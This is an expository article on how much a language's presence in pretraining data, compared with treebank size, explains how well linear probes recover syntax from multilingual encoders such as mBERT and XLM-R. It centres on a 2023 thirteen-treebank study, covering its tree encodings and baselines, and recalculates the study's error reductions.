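# How much a language's presence in pretraining data matters for recovering its syntax from multilingual models, compared with the amount of labelled treebank data

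## Treebanks, probes and pretraining text

A multilingual language model is a neural network trained on plain text in many languages. The text doesn't mark which word is the subject of a sentence or which noun an adjective belongs to, yet the model's internal representations carry a good deal of this information. Researchers measure how much by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a sentence's grammatical structure from the numbers the model produces for each word. The probe learns from a treebank, a collection of sentences that linguists have analysed by hand. A good result may therefore come from the text used to train the model, the analysed sentences used to train the probe, or both.

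Bulgarian is a typical case. In *Assessment of Pre-Trained Models Across Languages and Grammars*, Muñoz-Ortiz, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2023) trained a probe on the output of a model called mBERT and recovered the correct grammatical link for 63.4% of the words in Bulgarian test sentences. mBERT had been trained on the Bulgarian Wikipedia, but the probe had also been trained on part of the Bulgarian treebank, which is large, with 11,138 trees. The score could therefore reflect structure that mBERT had already learned from Wikipedia or grammar that the probe learned from the trees.

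Comparing languages does not by itself separate the effect of pretraining text from that of labelled data, because a language with plenty of raw text often has plenty of labelled data too. Wu and Dredze (2020) faced this problem in *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?* when they tried to predict how well mBERT identifies names of people and places in 99 languages. A larger Wikipedia predicted better scores when they considered Wikipedia size alone, but the effect changed sign once they included the number of labelled sentences. The two quantities rose together partly because the labelled data also came from Wikipedia.

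### Dependency trees and their scores

A dependency tree links each word of a sentence, except the root, to one other word, its head, and names the relation between them. In "The dog chased a cat", the root is "chased". "Dog" depends on it as subject and "cat" as object, while "The" depends on "dog" and "a" on "cat", both as determiners.

Trees drawn by different teams are comparable only if the teams follow the same conventions. Universal Dependencies is a shared annotation scheme with one set of relations and guidelines for every language, so a subject has the same label in Bulgarian as in Welsh. Nearly all the experiments on this question use its treebanks. They cover about 100 languages, which Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues call a tiny fraction of the roughly 7,000 that exist. Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022) point out in *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of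 Multilingual Language Models* that the treebanks also differ in size and in the kind of text they contain, so a gap between two languages' scores may reflect the treebanks rather than the model. For comparisons across languages, they used a smaller set of parallel treebanks, which have the same sentences in each language.

Two scores come up often. The labelled attachment score (LAS) is the percentage of words given both the right head and the right relation. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the percentage of the correct tree's links that appear in the prediction, regardless of their label or which end is the head. The table shows the scores for two faulty analyses of the example sentence.

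| Word | Correct head and relation | Analysis A | Analysis B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | dog, determiner | dog, determiner | dog, determiner |
| dog | chased, subject | chased, subject | root |
| chased | root | root | dog, some other relation |
| a | cat, determiner | chased, determiner | cat, determiner |
| cat | chased, object | chased, subject | chased, object |
| LAS | | 3 of 5 words, 60% | 3 of 5 words, 60% |
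| UUAS | | 3 of 4 links, 75% | 4 of 4 links, 100% |

Analysis A attaches "a" to the wrong word and labels the object as a subject. Both errors lower LAS, but only the wrong attachment lowers UUAS. Analysis B wrongly makes "dog" the root and the verb its dependent, but it gets a perfect UUAS because every link joins the right pair of words.

It is also easier to score well on UUAS by luck. A rule that joins each word to the next one gets three of the four links in the example. In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) tried this rule on eleven languages, and it recovered 47.9% of the links on average, with 57.1% in Arabic and 41.5% in English. They use UUAS because their method, the structural probe, estimates distances between words, not labels or directions. A UUAS of 60 in one study therefore means something very different from an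 LAS of 60 in another.

Some treebanks contain constituent trees instead, which group words into nested phrases. For example, "a cat" is a noun phrase inside the verb phrase "chased a cat". The usual score is bracketing F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of the treebank's phrases that the parser found.

### The models

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text by predicting words. *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining* (Lample and Conneau, 2019) describes the two common versions. In left-to-right pretraining, the model predicts each word from the words before it; chatbots are built on models of this type. In masked pretraining, the training program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random. It replaces 80% of these with a blank and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged.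 The model then predicts the original tokens from the context on both sides. Models trained by masking are usually encoders, which produce a vector (a list of numbers) for each token instead of running text. A probe takes these vectors as its input.

Most of the probing work concerns two encoders, mBERT and XLM-R. Google released mBERT (multilingual BERT) in November 2018. It was trained on Wikipedia in the 104 languages with the largest editions, according to its Hugging Face page, *BERT multilingual base model (cased)*. Facebook AI released XLM-R a year later. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained it on 2.5 terabytes of filtered web pages in 100 languages. The switch from Wikipedia to web text mattered most for small languages, whose Wikipedias are often tiny. Wu and Dredze counted 6 million tokens of Mongolian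 in Wikipedia and 248 million in the web text.

These are old models, so probing them gives evidence about the technology of 2018 to 2020. They stayed in use for a surprisingly long time. Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *mmBERT*, still described XLM-R as the state of the art among encoders with very wide language coverage, though mBERT had by then mostly dropped out of use. Their own encoder covers 1,833 languages. Left-to-right models had long since overtaken encoders in size and popularity, but the same researchers note that the developers of many such models do not disclose their pretraining data. This is a serious obstacle here, because without that information nobody can separate the languages a model was trained on from those it was not.

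### Three ways to measure a language's place in pretraining

The crudest measure of a language's presence is whether the developers deliberately included it. This is easy to look up and gives experimenters two clear groups to compare. But it puts English and Yoruba in the same group, although Wu and Dredze measured the English Wikipedia at 15.5 GB and the Yoruba one at 10 MB. Including a language can also help very little if there is too little text. Conneau and colleagues estimate that a model of this kind usually needs at least a few hundred megabytes, and the separate models they trained on the Swahili and Urdu Wikipedias did about as well on a test of sentence understanding as a model that had started from random weights.

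A finer measure is the amount of text, in gigabytes or tokens. For Bulgarian, Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues give 0.2 to 0.4 GB for mBERT and 57.5 GB for XLM-R. XLM-R was trained on much more Bulgarian text, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The mBERT figure comes from Wu and Dredze, who used the size of Wikipedia's compressed download file, while the XLM-R figure is the size of the filtered text.

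Languages can also rank differently by gigabytes than by tokens. In the XLM-R corpus, Thai takes up slightly more space than German (71.7 GiB against 66.6) but has fewer than a fifth as many tokens (1.8 billion against 10.3 billion). Thai letters take more bytes to store than Latin ones, and Thai writing does not put spaces between words, so any word count depends on the software that splits the text. Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023) preferred to count characters in *UniMax* for that reason.

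The published data sizes also contain plain mistakes. Conneau and colleagues list Swedish with 77.8 million tokens in 12.1 GiB, or roughly 167 bytes per token, compared with about 6 for Danish. Most likely the two Swedish figures were swapped, and the true values are 77.8 GiB and 12.1 billion tokens. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues copied the 12.1 into their own table. One wrong entry will not overturn a result, but it can shift a correlation computed over ten or so languages.

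The measure closest to what happens in training is the share of the training examples that come from each language. Developers do not draw text in proportion to what they have, because English would then crowd out nearly everything else. They adjust the proportions with a formula that Lample and Conneau set out. If p(L) is language L's share of the available text, the model receives that language with probability

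q(L) = p(L)^α / Σ p(K)^α

where the sum runs over all languages K and α, the sampling exponent, lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 nothing changes. As α approaches 0, every language gets an equal share.

In a collection with only two languages, one with 100 GB of text and the other with 1 GB, the smaller language makes up 1/101 of the text, or about 1%. With an exponent of 0.3, the ratio between the two shrinks from 100 to 100^0.3, or about 4, so the smaller language supplies 1/(1 + 4), or about 20%, of the training examples. With an exponent of 0.7, the ratio falls only to about 25, and the smaller language supplies just under 4% of the examples.

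| Exponent | Share of the 1 GB language | Where developers used it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | no adjustment |
| 0.7 | 3.8% | mBERT; XLM-R according to Blevins and colleagues; first stage of mmBERT |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | second stage of mmBERT |
| 0.3 | 20.1% | XLM-R as published; last stage of mmBERT |

XLM-R appears twice because the sources conflict on its exponent. Conneau and colleagues report 0.3, and Chung and colleagues later repeat it as a "temperature" of 3.33, which is 1 divided by 0.3. (Their figure for mBERT, 1.43, corresponds to 0.7.) But Blevins and colleagues, who retrained XLM-R from scratch to study how it learns, state in an appendix that the original model used 0.7 and that the published number is wrong. They do not say how they know, but they thank Naman Goyal, one of XLM-R's creators, for advice on the retraining, so the correction is probably right.

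The choice of exponent makes a modest difference for Bulgarian. XLM-R's corpus has about five times as much English as Bulgarian, so the model would have been trained on English 1.6 times as often with the lower exponent and 3.2 times as often with the higher. For Xhosa, with about 0.1 GiB, the two figures are 11 and roughly 270. (These ratios use gigabytes; the developers counted sentences, which would shift them somewhat.) Relying on XLM-R's published exponent may therefore overstate a small language's share of training, relative to English, by a factor of more than twenty.

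Developers can only give a small language a larger share of training by showing the model the same pages repeatedly. Chung and colleagues calculate that an exponent of 0.3, applied to a web corpus of about a hundred languages and a budget of a trillion tokens, repeats the text of the smallest languages more than 100 times. In their experiments, the largest models began to memorise the repeated text, and performance on new text in those languages got worse. They therefore capped the number of repetitions. To avoid excessive repetition, Marone and colleagues instead added more than 1,700 of mmBERT's languages only in the short final phase of training.

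All three measures are inexact because some text labelled Bulgarian is not Bulgarian, and some text in unlisted languages gets into the corpora. Web corpora rely on software to identify the language of each page, and it is often wrong for small languages. Chung and colleagues report that in mC4, a widely used web corpus, only 40% of the documents labelled Marathi were well-formed Marathi. Half were in other languages, and the remaining tenth was not language at all. When they raised the confidence threshold for identifying a language, they lost 6.1% of the whole corpus but 86% of the Welsh. mBERT and XLM-R were not trained on mC4, but XLM-R's corpus also relied on automatic language identification and may have the same fault.

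Blevins and Zettlemoyer, in a 2022 paper on models meant to learn only English, called stray text of this kind language contamination. Because of it, calling a language absent from the pretraining data can only mean that nobody included it on purpose. If some of its text slipped in anyway, a comparison between listed and unlisted languages will tend to understate the effect of having no text at all. A listed language may also have had much less usable text than its size in gigabytes suggests.

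### Probes and their controls

To probe a model, a researcher feeds it sentences from a treebank, collects the vector for each word, and trains a classifier to predict some grammatical property from those vectors. The model stays frozen, meaning its weights do not change. Updating them would be fine-tuning, and a good score would then show what the model can learn from the treebank rather than what it had learned before.

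Probes are deliberately small. The part-of-speech probe of Blevins and colleagues is a single linear layer. For each possible label, it multiplies each of the 768 numbers in a word's vector by a weight and adds up the results, then it picks the label with the highest total. With the 17 parts of speech in Universal Dependencies, the probe has about 13,000 weights, compared with 270 million in the model. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues first rewrite each tree as one label per word, which lets them recover whole trees with the same kind of layer.

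Researchers keep the probe small because a powerful one could learn to parse from the treebank alone. A deep network trained on thousands of Bulgarian trees becomes an ordinary Bulgarian parser. All it would need from the language model is vectors that distinguish one word from another, so its score would be weak evidence of what the model had learned from text. A linear layer can learn much less from the trees, but it can still learn, for instance, that a particular preposition nearly always attaches to a word on its right, even if the model's vectors encode no syntax.

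One defence is the random-weights baseline. The experimenter replaces the model's weights with random numbers and trains the same probe on the same trees. The result is an estimate of what the probe achieves without pretraining. For Bulgarian, mBERT gets an LAS of 20.8 with random weights and 63.4 with its trained ones. So the trees and the probe account for about a third of the score, and pretraining adds the other 42.6 points.

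Raw scores can be very misleading without the baseline, because some treebanks are evidently easier than others. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues got 45.2 from random weights on K'iche', a Mayan language absent from mBERT's training text. That is slightly higher than the 44.9 they got from the fully trained model on Welsh, which mBERT's training text does include.

Studies sometimes use the same name for different baselines, however. Chi and colleagues randomised mBERT's attention layers, which combine information from different words, but kept the trained vectors that represent each word piece without context. Their baseline therefore retains some of what mBERT learned in pretraining. It averaged 52.9 UUAS over eleven languages, only five points above the rule that joins neighbouring words. A gain over this baseline measures what the trained attention layers add, which is only part of the benefit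 of pretraining.

The other defence, the control task, tests the probe rather than the model. Hewitt and Liang proposed it in 2019. In Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues' summary, the probe has to learn a random task with the same number of possible outputs as the real one, such as predicting parts of speech that have been assigned arbitrarily to every word in the vocabulary. A language model can't have learned these labels from its pretraining text, so a probe that predicts them correctly has memorised them, which makes its success on real grammar suspect too. The probe's results are more credible if it does well on the real labels but poorly on the arbitrary ones.

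Both controls help separate what the model learned from what the probe learned, but neither shows which pretraining text the model learned from. mBERT was trained on the Bulgarian Wikipedia and also on those in Russian, Serbian and Macedonian, which are closely related to Bulgarian, so some of the 42.6 points may come from text in those languages. The baseline also doesn't show how far the 63.4 would fall if the probe were trained on 1,000 trees instead of several thousand. Measuring these effects requires varying the pretraining text or the number of trees.

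## The thirteen-treebank study: how trees were read out of four multilingual models

The Bulgarian scores above come from an experiment in which Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues compared the roles of pretraining text and labelled trees. They probed four existing models, without retraining them, on treebanks of very different sizes, including some in languages that none of the models had been pretrained on. They concluded that a language's presence in pretraining matters more than the size of its treebank. The strength of that conclusion depends on what the scores measure, which in turn depends on how the researchers reduced a tree to something a very small probe can predict.

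### One label per word

Because a linear probe picks one label per word, the researchers rewrote each tree as a row of labels. They tried three such encodings for dependency trees. In all three, a word's label has two parts. One part is the word's relation to its head, such as subject or determiner, and the other says where the links go. Only the second part differs between encodings. This is how each one handles "The dog chased a cat":

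| Word | Head offset | Brackets | Parser actions | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | +1 | none | SHIFT, LEFT | determiner |
| dog | +1 | `<\` | SHIFT, LEFT | subject |
| chased | root | `<\` | SHIFT | root |
| a | +1 | `/` | SHIFT, LEFT | determiner |
| cat | −2 | `<\>` | SHIFT, RIGHT, RIGHT | object |

The head offset, the simplest, is the number of steps from a word to its head, positive if the head is to the right and negative if it is to the left. "Cat" gets −2 because "chased" is two words back. "Chased" has no head in the sentence, so the software attaches it to a dummy root at position 0, which gives it a literal offset of −3.

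In *Viable Dependency Parsing as Sequence Labeling*, Strzyz, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2019) trained the same network on English newspaper text with two ways of numbering heads. It reached an LAS of 88.7 when each label gave the head's position counted from the word itself, but only 42.7 when the label gave the head's absolute position in the sentence. A determiner just before its noun always has the relative label +1, whereas its absolute label changes with the noun's position.

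The bracket encoding turns each link into a pair of matching symbols. Two of the four symbols describe the word before the one that carries them:

- `<` means that the previous word has its head somewhere to the right.
- `\` means that this word has a dependent to its left.
- `/` means that the previous word has a dependent to its right.
- `>` means that this word has its head somewhere to the left.

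A word with several dependents on one side gets several copies of the symbol. To rebuild the tree, a program reads the labels from left to right and pairs each `\` with the latest unmatched `<`, and each `>` with the latest unmatched `/`. At "dog", the `<` marks "The" as waiting for a head, and the `\` supplies "dog". At "chased", the same pair attaches "dog" to "chased". The `/` at "a" records that "chased" still expects a dependent on its right. At "cat", `<\` attaches "a" to "cat", and `>` attaches "cat" to "chased". That leaves only "chased" without a head, so it is the root. (The formal definition also gives brackets to the link from the dummy root, which would add `/` to "The" and `>` to "chased". The 2023 study leaves that link out of its illustration.)

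One set of brackets fails when two links in the same direction cross. In "A dog arrived with a limp yesterday", "limp" depends on "dog" and "yesterday" on "arrived". The program would pair the first closing bracket with the latest opening one, so it would attach "limp" to "arrived" and "yesterday" to "dog". In *Bracketing Encodings for 2-Planar Dependency Parsing*, Strzyz, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2020) added a second set of brackets, marked with stars, which the program matches separately. The first set (or "plane") holds every link it can, and the second takes links that would cross one already there. Two planes cover about 99.9% of the structures in treebanks. The second plane stays empty for a sentence like "The dog chased a cat", where no links cross, but in the Ancient Greek treebank 64% of sentences have at least one link that breaks the normal nesting.

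The parser-action encoding comes from Gómez-Rodríguez, Strzyz and Vilares (2020), in *A Unifying Theory of Transition-based and Sequence Labeling Parsing*. Many parsers build a tree through a series of small actions while reading the sentence from left to right. The one used here, called arc-hybrid, has three:

- SHIFT moves the next unread word onto a stack.
- LEFT takes the top word off the stack and makes it a dependent of the next unread word.
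- RIGHT takes the top word off the stack and makes it a dependent of the word beneath it.

For the example sentence, the series is SHIFT, LEFT, SHIFT, LEFT, SHIFT, SHIFT, LEFT, SHIFT, RIGHT, RIGHT. The last action attaches "chased" to the dummy root. Each word has exactly one SHIFT, so cutting the series before each SHIFT gives one chunk per word, which is that word's label. These labels are less direct than the others, because whether the label for "chased" is right depends on what the parser did with the words before it.

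The row of labels a probe predicts does not always form a tree. It may contain an offset that points outside the sentence, or make two words each other's heads. The researchers applied the repair rules published with each encoding. For brackets, the program discards unmatched symbols, attaches any word without a head to the root of the sentence, and breaks a loop by deleting its leftmost link. Some repairs will be correct by chance, but this also happens in the random-weights baseline.

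Constituent trees need a different encoding, which Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2018), in *Constituent Parsing as Sequence Labeling*, devised. It describes how much of the tree each word shares with the next word. In "The dog chased a cat", the sentence (S) consists of a noun phrase (NP) and a verb phrase (VP), and the verb phrase contains another noun phrase. "The" and "dog" lie together inside two of these units, S and NP. "Dog" and "chased" share only S, "chased" and "a" share S and VP, and "a" and "cat" share S, VP and NP. The counts are therefore 2, 1, 2 and 3. The label stores the change from the previous count, along with the name of the smallest shared unit:

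| Word | Change in shared levels | Smallest shared unit |
|---|---|---|
| The | +2 | NP |
| dog | −1 | S |
| chased | +1 | VP |
| a | +1 | NP |
| cat | dummy label | dummy label |

"Cat" has no next word, so it gets a dummy value. A third part of the label covers single-word phrases, which no pair of words can share. In "Dogs bark", it would record that "Dogs" is a noun phrase by itself. The example sentence has no such phrase, so this part is empty for every word.

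### Why a single linear layer

The linear layer labels each word using only that word's vector, so it can correctly label "cat" with −2 only if the vector for "cat" already reflects where the head is. A stronger classifier could compute the head's position itself.

An earlier English-only study, *Parsing as Pretraining* (Vilares, Strzyz and colleagues, 2020), shows how much the choice of classifier matters. It trained a linear layer and a two-layer BiLSTM to predict constituent labels. A BiLSTM is a network that reads the whole sentence in both directions before it labels anything. Each classifier used either frozen vectors from BERT, the English forerunner of mBERT, or a fixed random vector for every word. With random vectors, the linear layer reached an F1 of 32.9 and the BiLSTM 80.7. With BERT's vectors, the scores were 78.2 and 92.2. The BiLSTM parsed better in both cases, but it cut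 BERT's lead over random vectors from 45 points to less than 12, so its scores alone would suggest that BERT had learned little syntax.

Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues reused this linear layer and added more languages and encodings. Models split many words into pieces, and the probe labels every piece, so the researchers used the first piece's label for the whole word.

### Three conditions and one formula

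The study tested every combination of model and treebank in three conditions: with frozen weights, with random weights, and with fine-tuning, as one would do to build a real parser. Training in each condition took 20 passes over the training trees in batches of 128. The learning rate was 0.002 for the frozen and random models and 0.00005 for fine-tuning. The final runs used about 60 hours of GPU time in total on two consumer cards, and the code is public.

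Because the random-weights score varies so much between treebanks, the researchers calculated how many of the baseline's errors pretraining removes. Let R be the random-weights score and F the frozen score. The baseline gets 100 − R per cent of the words wrong and the frozen model 100 − F per cent. The difference between the two is

(100 − R) − (100 − F) = F − R

and dividing it by the baseline's errors gives

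error reduction = (F − R) / (100 − R)

For Bulgarian in mBERT, R is 20.8 and F is 63.4. The baseline is wrong on 79.2% of words and the frozen model on 36.6%, so pretraining removes 42.6 of the 79.2 points of error, or 53.8%.

With this formula, the same gain counts for more when there were fewer errors left to remove. A rise from 80 to 90 halves the errors, while a rise from 10 to 20 removes only a ninth of them. The result is negative when the frozen model does worse than the random one. The researchers also used the formula to compare the frozen and fine-tuned conditions. Fine-tuning raised mBERT's Bulgarian score from 63.4 to 90.4, removing about 74% of the remaining errors. The linear probe therefore recovered a good deal of Bulgarian syntax from mBERT, but much less than a parser built on the same model.

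### The treebanks and the models

The 13 dependency treebanks come from version 2.9 of Universal Dependencies. The researchers chose languages that were either in the pretraining data of all four models or in none of it. Six were in none:

- Skolt Sami, spoken mainly in Finland (200 trees)
- Guajajara, from Brazil (284)
- Ligurian, from Italy (316)
- Bhojpuri, from India and Nepal (357)
- K'iche', from Guatemala (1,435)
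- Ancient Greek (13,919)

The other seven were Welsh (2,111 trees), Armenian (2,502), Vietnamese (3,000), Chinese (4,997), Basque (8,993), Turkish (9,761) and Bulgarian (11,138).

The ten constituent treebanks range from 5,000 trees for Swedish and Hebrew to 50,734 for Chinese. All ten are in languages that were included in pretraining, because the researchers knew of no constituent treebank for a language that was not. This half of the study therefore cannot test what happens when a language is missing from pretraining.

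Besides mBERT and XLM-R, the researchers tested two versions of CANINE, which Clark, Garrette and colleagues (*CANINE*, 2021) trained on the same 104 Wikipedias as mBERT. CANINE takes in single characters instead of word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. It merges every four positions into one to save computation, processes the result in 12 layers like mBERT's, and then expands it to produce one vector per character.

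In pretraining, CANINE-c predicts hidden characters one by one, while CANINE-s predicts hidden word pieces, using a vocabulary that the developers then discard. Both versions output one vector per character, so the "first piece" from which the researchers took a word's label was its first letter.

### Results by encoding, model and type of tree

The average scores were as follows, with LAS from the bracket encoding for dependencies and F1 for constituents:

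| Model | Dependencies: random | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Constituents: random | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 18.0 | 34.9 | 57.5 | 28.2 | 60.1 | 85.8 |
| XLM-R | 17.4 | 25.8 | 55.1 | 27.8 | 49.6 | 86.8 |
| CANINE-s | 19.2 | 21.1 | 34.4 | 27.2 | 33.7 | 69.0 |
| CANINE-c | 18.9 | 13.9 | 20.3 | 27.0 | 25.4 | 58.2 |

The choice of encoding barely changed the average frozen score. mBERT got 34.9 with brackets, 34.5 with parser actions and 34.2 with offsets, and XLM-R stayed between 25.3 and 25.8. The researchers take this as a sign that the method is consistent, and the encodings do rank the models the same way. They agree less when the scores are compared with the baselines, because offsets are easier to guess. Randomized mBERT scored 22.2 with offsets but only 18.0 with brackets, so mBERT's error reduction, calculated from these averages, is 15.4% with offsets and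 20.6% with brackets.

Individual languages vary more. Bulgarian's frozen score in mBERT drops from 63.4 with brackets to 54.3 with offsets, and its error reduction drops from 53.8% to 38.5%. Ligurian instead rises from 7.2 to 21.2. The limits of the encodings seem to matter less. Arc-hybrid cannot produce crossing links, which are very common in Ancient Greek, yet mBERT scored 24.3 on that language with arc-hybrid and just under 24 with the other encodings.

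The researchers used the bracket encoding, which had proved robust in earlier work, for most of their analysis. *Not All Linearizations Are Equally Data-Hungry in Sequence Labeling Parsing* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Strzyz and Vilares, 2021) tested parsers trained without a pretrained language model or part-of-speech input. With 100 training sentences, parsers using two-plane brackets found the correct head for 9.3 percentage points more words than parsers using offsets that count by part of speech ("the second verb to the left"). With 10,000 sentences, the lead was 1.5 points. The 2023 study did not use such offsets because rebuilding the tree from them would have required part-of-speech tags from outside the model.

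XLM-R's ranking below mBERT is more surprising, because XLM-R had far more pretraining text and usually does better on practical tasks. When frozen, it trailed mBERT on all ten constituent treebanks and on 12 of the 13 dependency treebanks, and tied on the other, Ancient Greek. The models kept the same order for short and long dependencies in both directions, so the gap did not come from one particular kind of link. For constituents, XLM-R did much worse on long phrases than on short ones.

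Fine-tuning largely reversed this order. XLM-R then beat mBERT on all ten constituent treebanks, though only by a point on average. On dependencies, the two models were practically level after correcting two XLM-R scores that cannot be right as published. The study reports 48.7 for Turkish and 88.1 for Bulgarian, but the error reductions in the same rows imply about 72.9 and 92.0. The Turkish figure is identical to the one for CANINE-s and is probably a copying slip. With the implied values, XLM-R's average rises from 55.1 to 57.2, against 57.5 for mBERT, and it beats mBERT on seven of the 13 treebanks.

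CANINE-c did worse than its own random-weights baseline on 12 of the 13 dependency treebanks when using brackets, and on seven of the ten constituent treebanks. CANINE-s did better, but its average gain on dependencies was only two points. The study reports that CANINE-s beat the baseline on every constituent treebank, but its table shows CANINE-s slightly below the baseline on Hebrew, at 40.2 against 41.0.

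CANINE-c was ahead on only one dependency treebank, Chinese, and on the Chinese, Korean and German constituent treebanks. The researchers point out that a Chinese character stands for a whole unit of meaning and a Korean one for a syllable, so each carries more information than a letter does. This doesn't explain the German result. They conclude from the CANINE results that a model needs word pieces to represent syntax.

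Finally, the study tested the conjecture in *Parsing as Pretraining* that masked pretraining suits constituents better than dependencies. Vilares and colleagues reasoned that filling a gap between a determiner and a noun seems to require some idea of a phrase. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues found no clear evidence for the conjecture.

Basque and Chinese have treebanks of both kinds, so they allow a rough check. The error reductions below follow from the published scores:

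| Language and model | Dependencies | Constituents |
|---|---|---|
| Basque, mBERT | 33.6% | 35.7% |
| Basque, XLM-R | 28.6% | 20.2% |
| Chinese, mBERT | 34.9% | 48.3% |
| Chinese, XLM-R | 16.0% | 40.7% |

The Chinese results favour constituents, but the Chinese constituent treebank is ten times the size of the dependency treebank. The two Basque treebanks are similar in size, and the results differ between models. LAS and F1 also measure different things, so equal error reductions would not prove that a model had learned both kinds of structure equally well.

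### What a low frozen score means

A low frozen score could mean that the model has learned little syntax, or that it has learned syntax in a form that one linear layer cannot extract. CANINE-c shows that the second can happen. It scores below a model with random weights, which has learned no syntax, so a lack of syntactic knowledge cannot explain the gap. Random weights probably preserve traces of a word's identity and position that a linear layer can use to guess many short links. Pretraining may have rearranged that information so that the probe could no longer use it.

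CANINE-s could beat CANINE-c on the probe even if the two had learned the same amount of syntax, because they were pretrained differently. In CANINE-s, the vector of a single character, chosen at random within the hidden piece, must identify the whole piece through one simple output layer. The probe uses the vector for a word's first letter in a very similar way. In CANINE-c, the output passes through a further small network before the model predicts any characters, so the vectors don't have to be easy to read. The claim that models need word pieces therefore goes further than this experiment can support.

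Still, some of CANINE-c's problems come from the model itself, not from how trees were read out of it. When Clark and colleagues fine-tuned it to find names in text, it scored 74.0 against mBERT's 87.8 on a set of European languages, although it beat mBERT at finding the passage that answers a question. They attributed the lower name-finding score to mBERT's vocabulary, which makes it easier to memorise particular words. A model that stores less information about individual words may well parse worse too.

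Fine-tuning raises CANINE-c's score on English constituents from 9.6 to 82.4, but this doesn't prove that pretraining had already taught the model the syntax that the probe missed. Fine-tuning also teaches the model new syntax, and the English treebank has nearly 40,000 trees to learn from. On the same treebank, Vilares and colleagues reached 88.0 with a BiLSTM that started from random word vectors and had no pretraining. To separate what the model learned in pretraining from what it learned in fine-tuning, the study would have needed a fourth condition, in which the researchers fine-tuned a model with random weights.

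The comparison between XLM-R and mBERT is more informative, because both models were fine-tuned on the same trees and have the same number of layers. If XLM-R matches or beats mBERT after fine-tuning, the most likely reason is that its pretraining gave it something useful for parsing that the linear layer could not extract, though its larger vocabulary may also help. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues infer from the frozen scores that longer training on more data is not a key factor in encoding syntax better, but the fine-tuned scores make that doubtful.

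The probe also reads only the model's final output. *Schrödinger's Tree*, a review of this research by Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), cites evidence that BERT's vectors shift across layers from representing properties of single words to representing syntax and meaning. Syntax that is easy to read in the middle layers may be harder to read at the top, where the model is about to predict a word. Kulmizev and Nivre also distinguish between a property that is present in the vectors and one that the model uses, and a probe's score on a frozen model cannot show whether the model uses a property.

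High scores can also mislead. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) argues that probing studies confuse syntax with meaning. A probe might link "dog" to "chased" as its subject because dogs often chase things, whatever the grammar of the sentence. According to Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues, the probes in that paper still beat their baselines after the researchers removed such clues, so meaning explains only part of the scores.

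For these reasons, the error reduction is best read as the amount of structure that one linear layer can extract from a model's last layer, so it is a poor basis for ranking models with different designs. It is safer for comparing languages within one model, but Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues note that mBERT's vocabulary often splits words badly in languages with little text. The probe predicts a word's label from its first piece, so a language absent from pretraining may score low partly because that piece is a meaningless fragment.

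## The thirteen-treebank study: presence in pretraining against treebank size

Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues claim in their abstract that a language's occurrence in the pretraining data matters more than the amount of "task data", the labelled trees that train the probe. In the body of the paper, they write more cautiously that treebank size is "not a primary factor" and that pretraining data is "an important factor".

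They base their argument on two patterns in the error reductions, the share of the random-weights baseline's errors that pretraining removes. First, languages absent from pretraining had lower error reductions than languages present in it. This held for Ancient Greek, which has the largest treebank, and for languages with a few hundred trees. Second, among the languages with large treebanks, more trees did not clearly bring higher error reductions. The researchers reported no statistical test of either pattern and did not estimate how large the effects of pretraining presence and treebank size are.

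The stronger claim is hard to judge unless it specifies a difference in treebank size. A language is either in the pretraining data or not, but one treebank can be twice the size of another or, as with Ancient Greek and Skolt Sami, 70 times the size. Presence could easily matter more than doubling a treebank but less than making it 70 times larger.

### The thirteen languages side by side

The study plots the error reductions as bars without printing their values, so the percentages below come from applying its formula to the published scores for the bracket encoding. The correlations and other estimates that follow are also new calculations from those scores.

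| Language | Trees | Words | In pretraining | XLM-R text (GB) | Error reduction, mBERT | Error reduction, XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolt Sami | 200 | 2,500 | no | none | −2.6% | −8.5% |
| Guajajara | 284 | 2,100 | no | none | −1.3% | −25.2% |
| Ligurian | 316 | 6,900 | no | none | 4.4% | −2.3% |
| Bhojpuri | 357 | 6,700 | no | none | 3.0% | −1.6% |
| K'iche' | 1,435 | 10,000 | no | none | 10.6% | −14.0% |
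| Welsh | 2,111 | 41,200 | yes | 0.8 | 29.0% | 5.8% |
| Armenian | 2,502 | 52,600 | yes | 5.5 | 27.9% | 20.4% |
| Vietnamese | 3,000 | 43,800 | yes | 137.3 | 26.6% | 11.6% |
| Chinese | 4,997 | 128,300 | yes | 46.9 | 34.9% | 16.0% |
| Basque | 8,993 | 121,400 | yes | 2.0 | 33.6% | 28.6% |
| Turkish | 9,761 | 122,400 | yes | 20.9 | 28.6% | 27.2% |
| Bulgarian | 11,138 | 156,100 | yes | 57.5 | 53.8% | 42.5% |
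| Ancient Greek | 13,919 | 203,000 | no | none | 18.3% | 19.3% |

The word counts include punctuation. The study lists 146,159 words for Bulgarian, but Universal Dependencies' *UD Bulgarian BTB* gives 156,149 for the same number of sentences, so the researchers probably swapped two digits. The tree counts cover the complete treebanks, including the sentences kept for testing, so each probe learned from fewer trees than the table lists.

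In mBERT, the languages present in pretraining do not overlap with the absent ones. The present languages range from 26.6% for Vietnamese to 53.8% for Bulgarian, and the absent ones from −2.6% for Skolt Sami to 18.3% for Ancient Greek. The groups don't overlap in the other two encodings either. With head offsets, the best absent language reaches 10.5% and the worst present one 18.6%, and with parser actions the figures are 11.5% and 22.6%. If neither presence nor the factors that accompany it made a difference, the chance of all six absent languages coming last would be 1 in 1,716.

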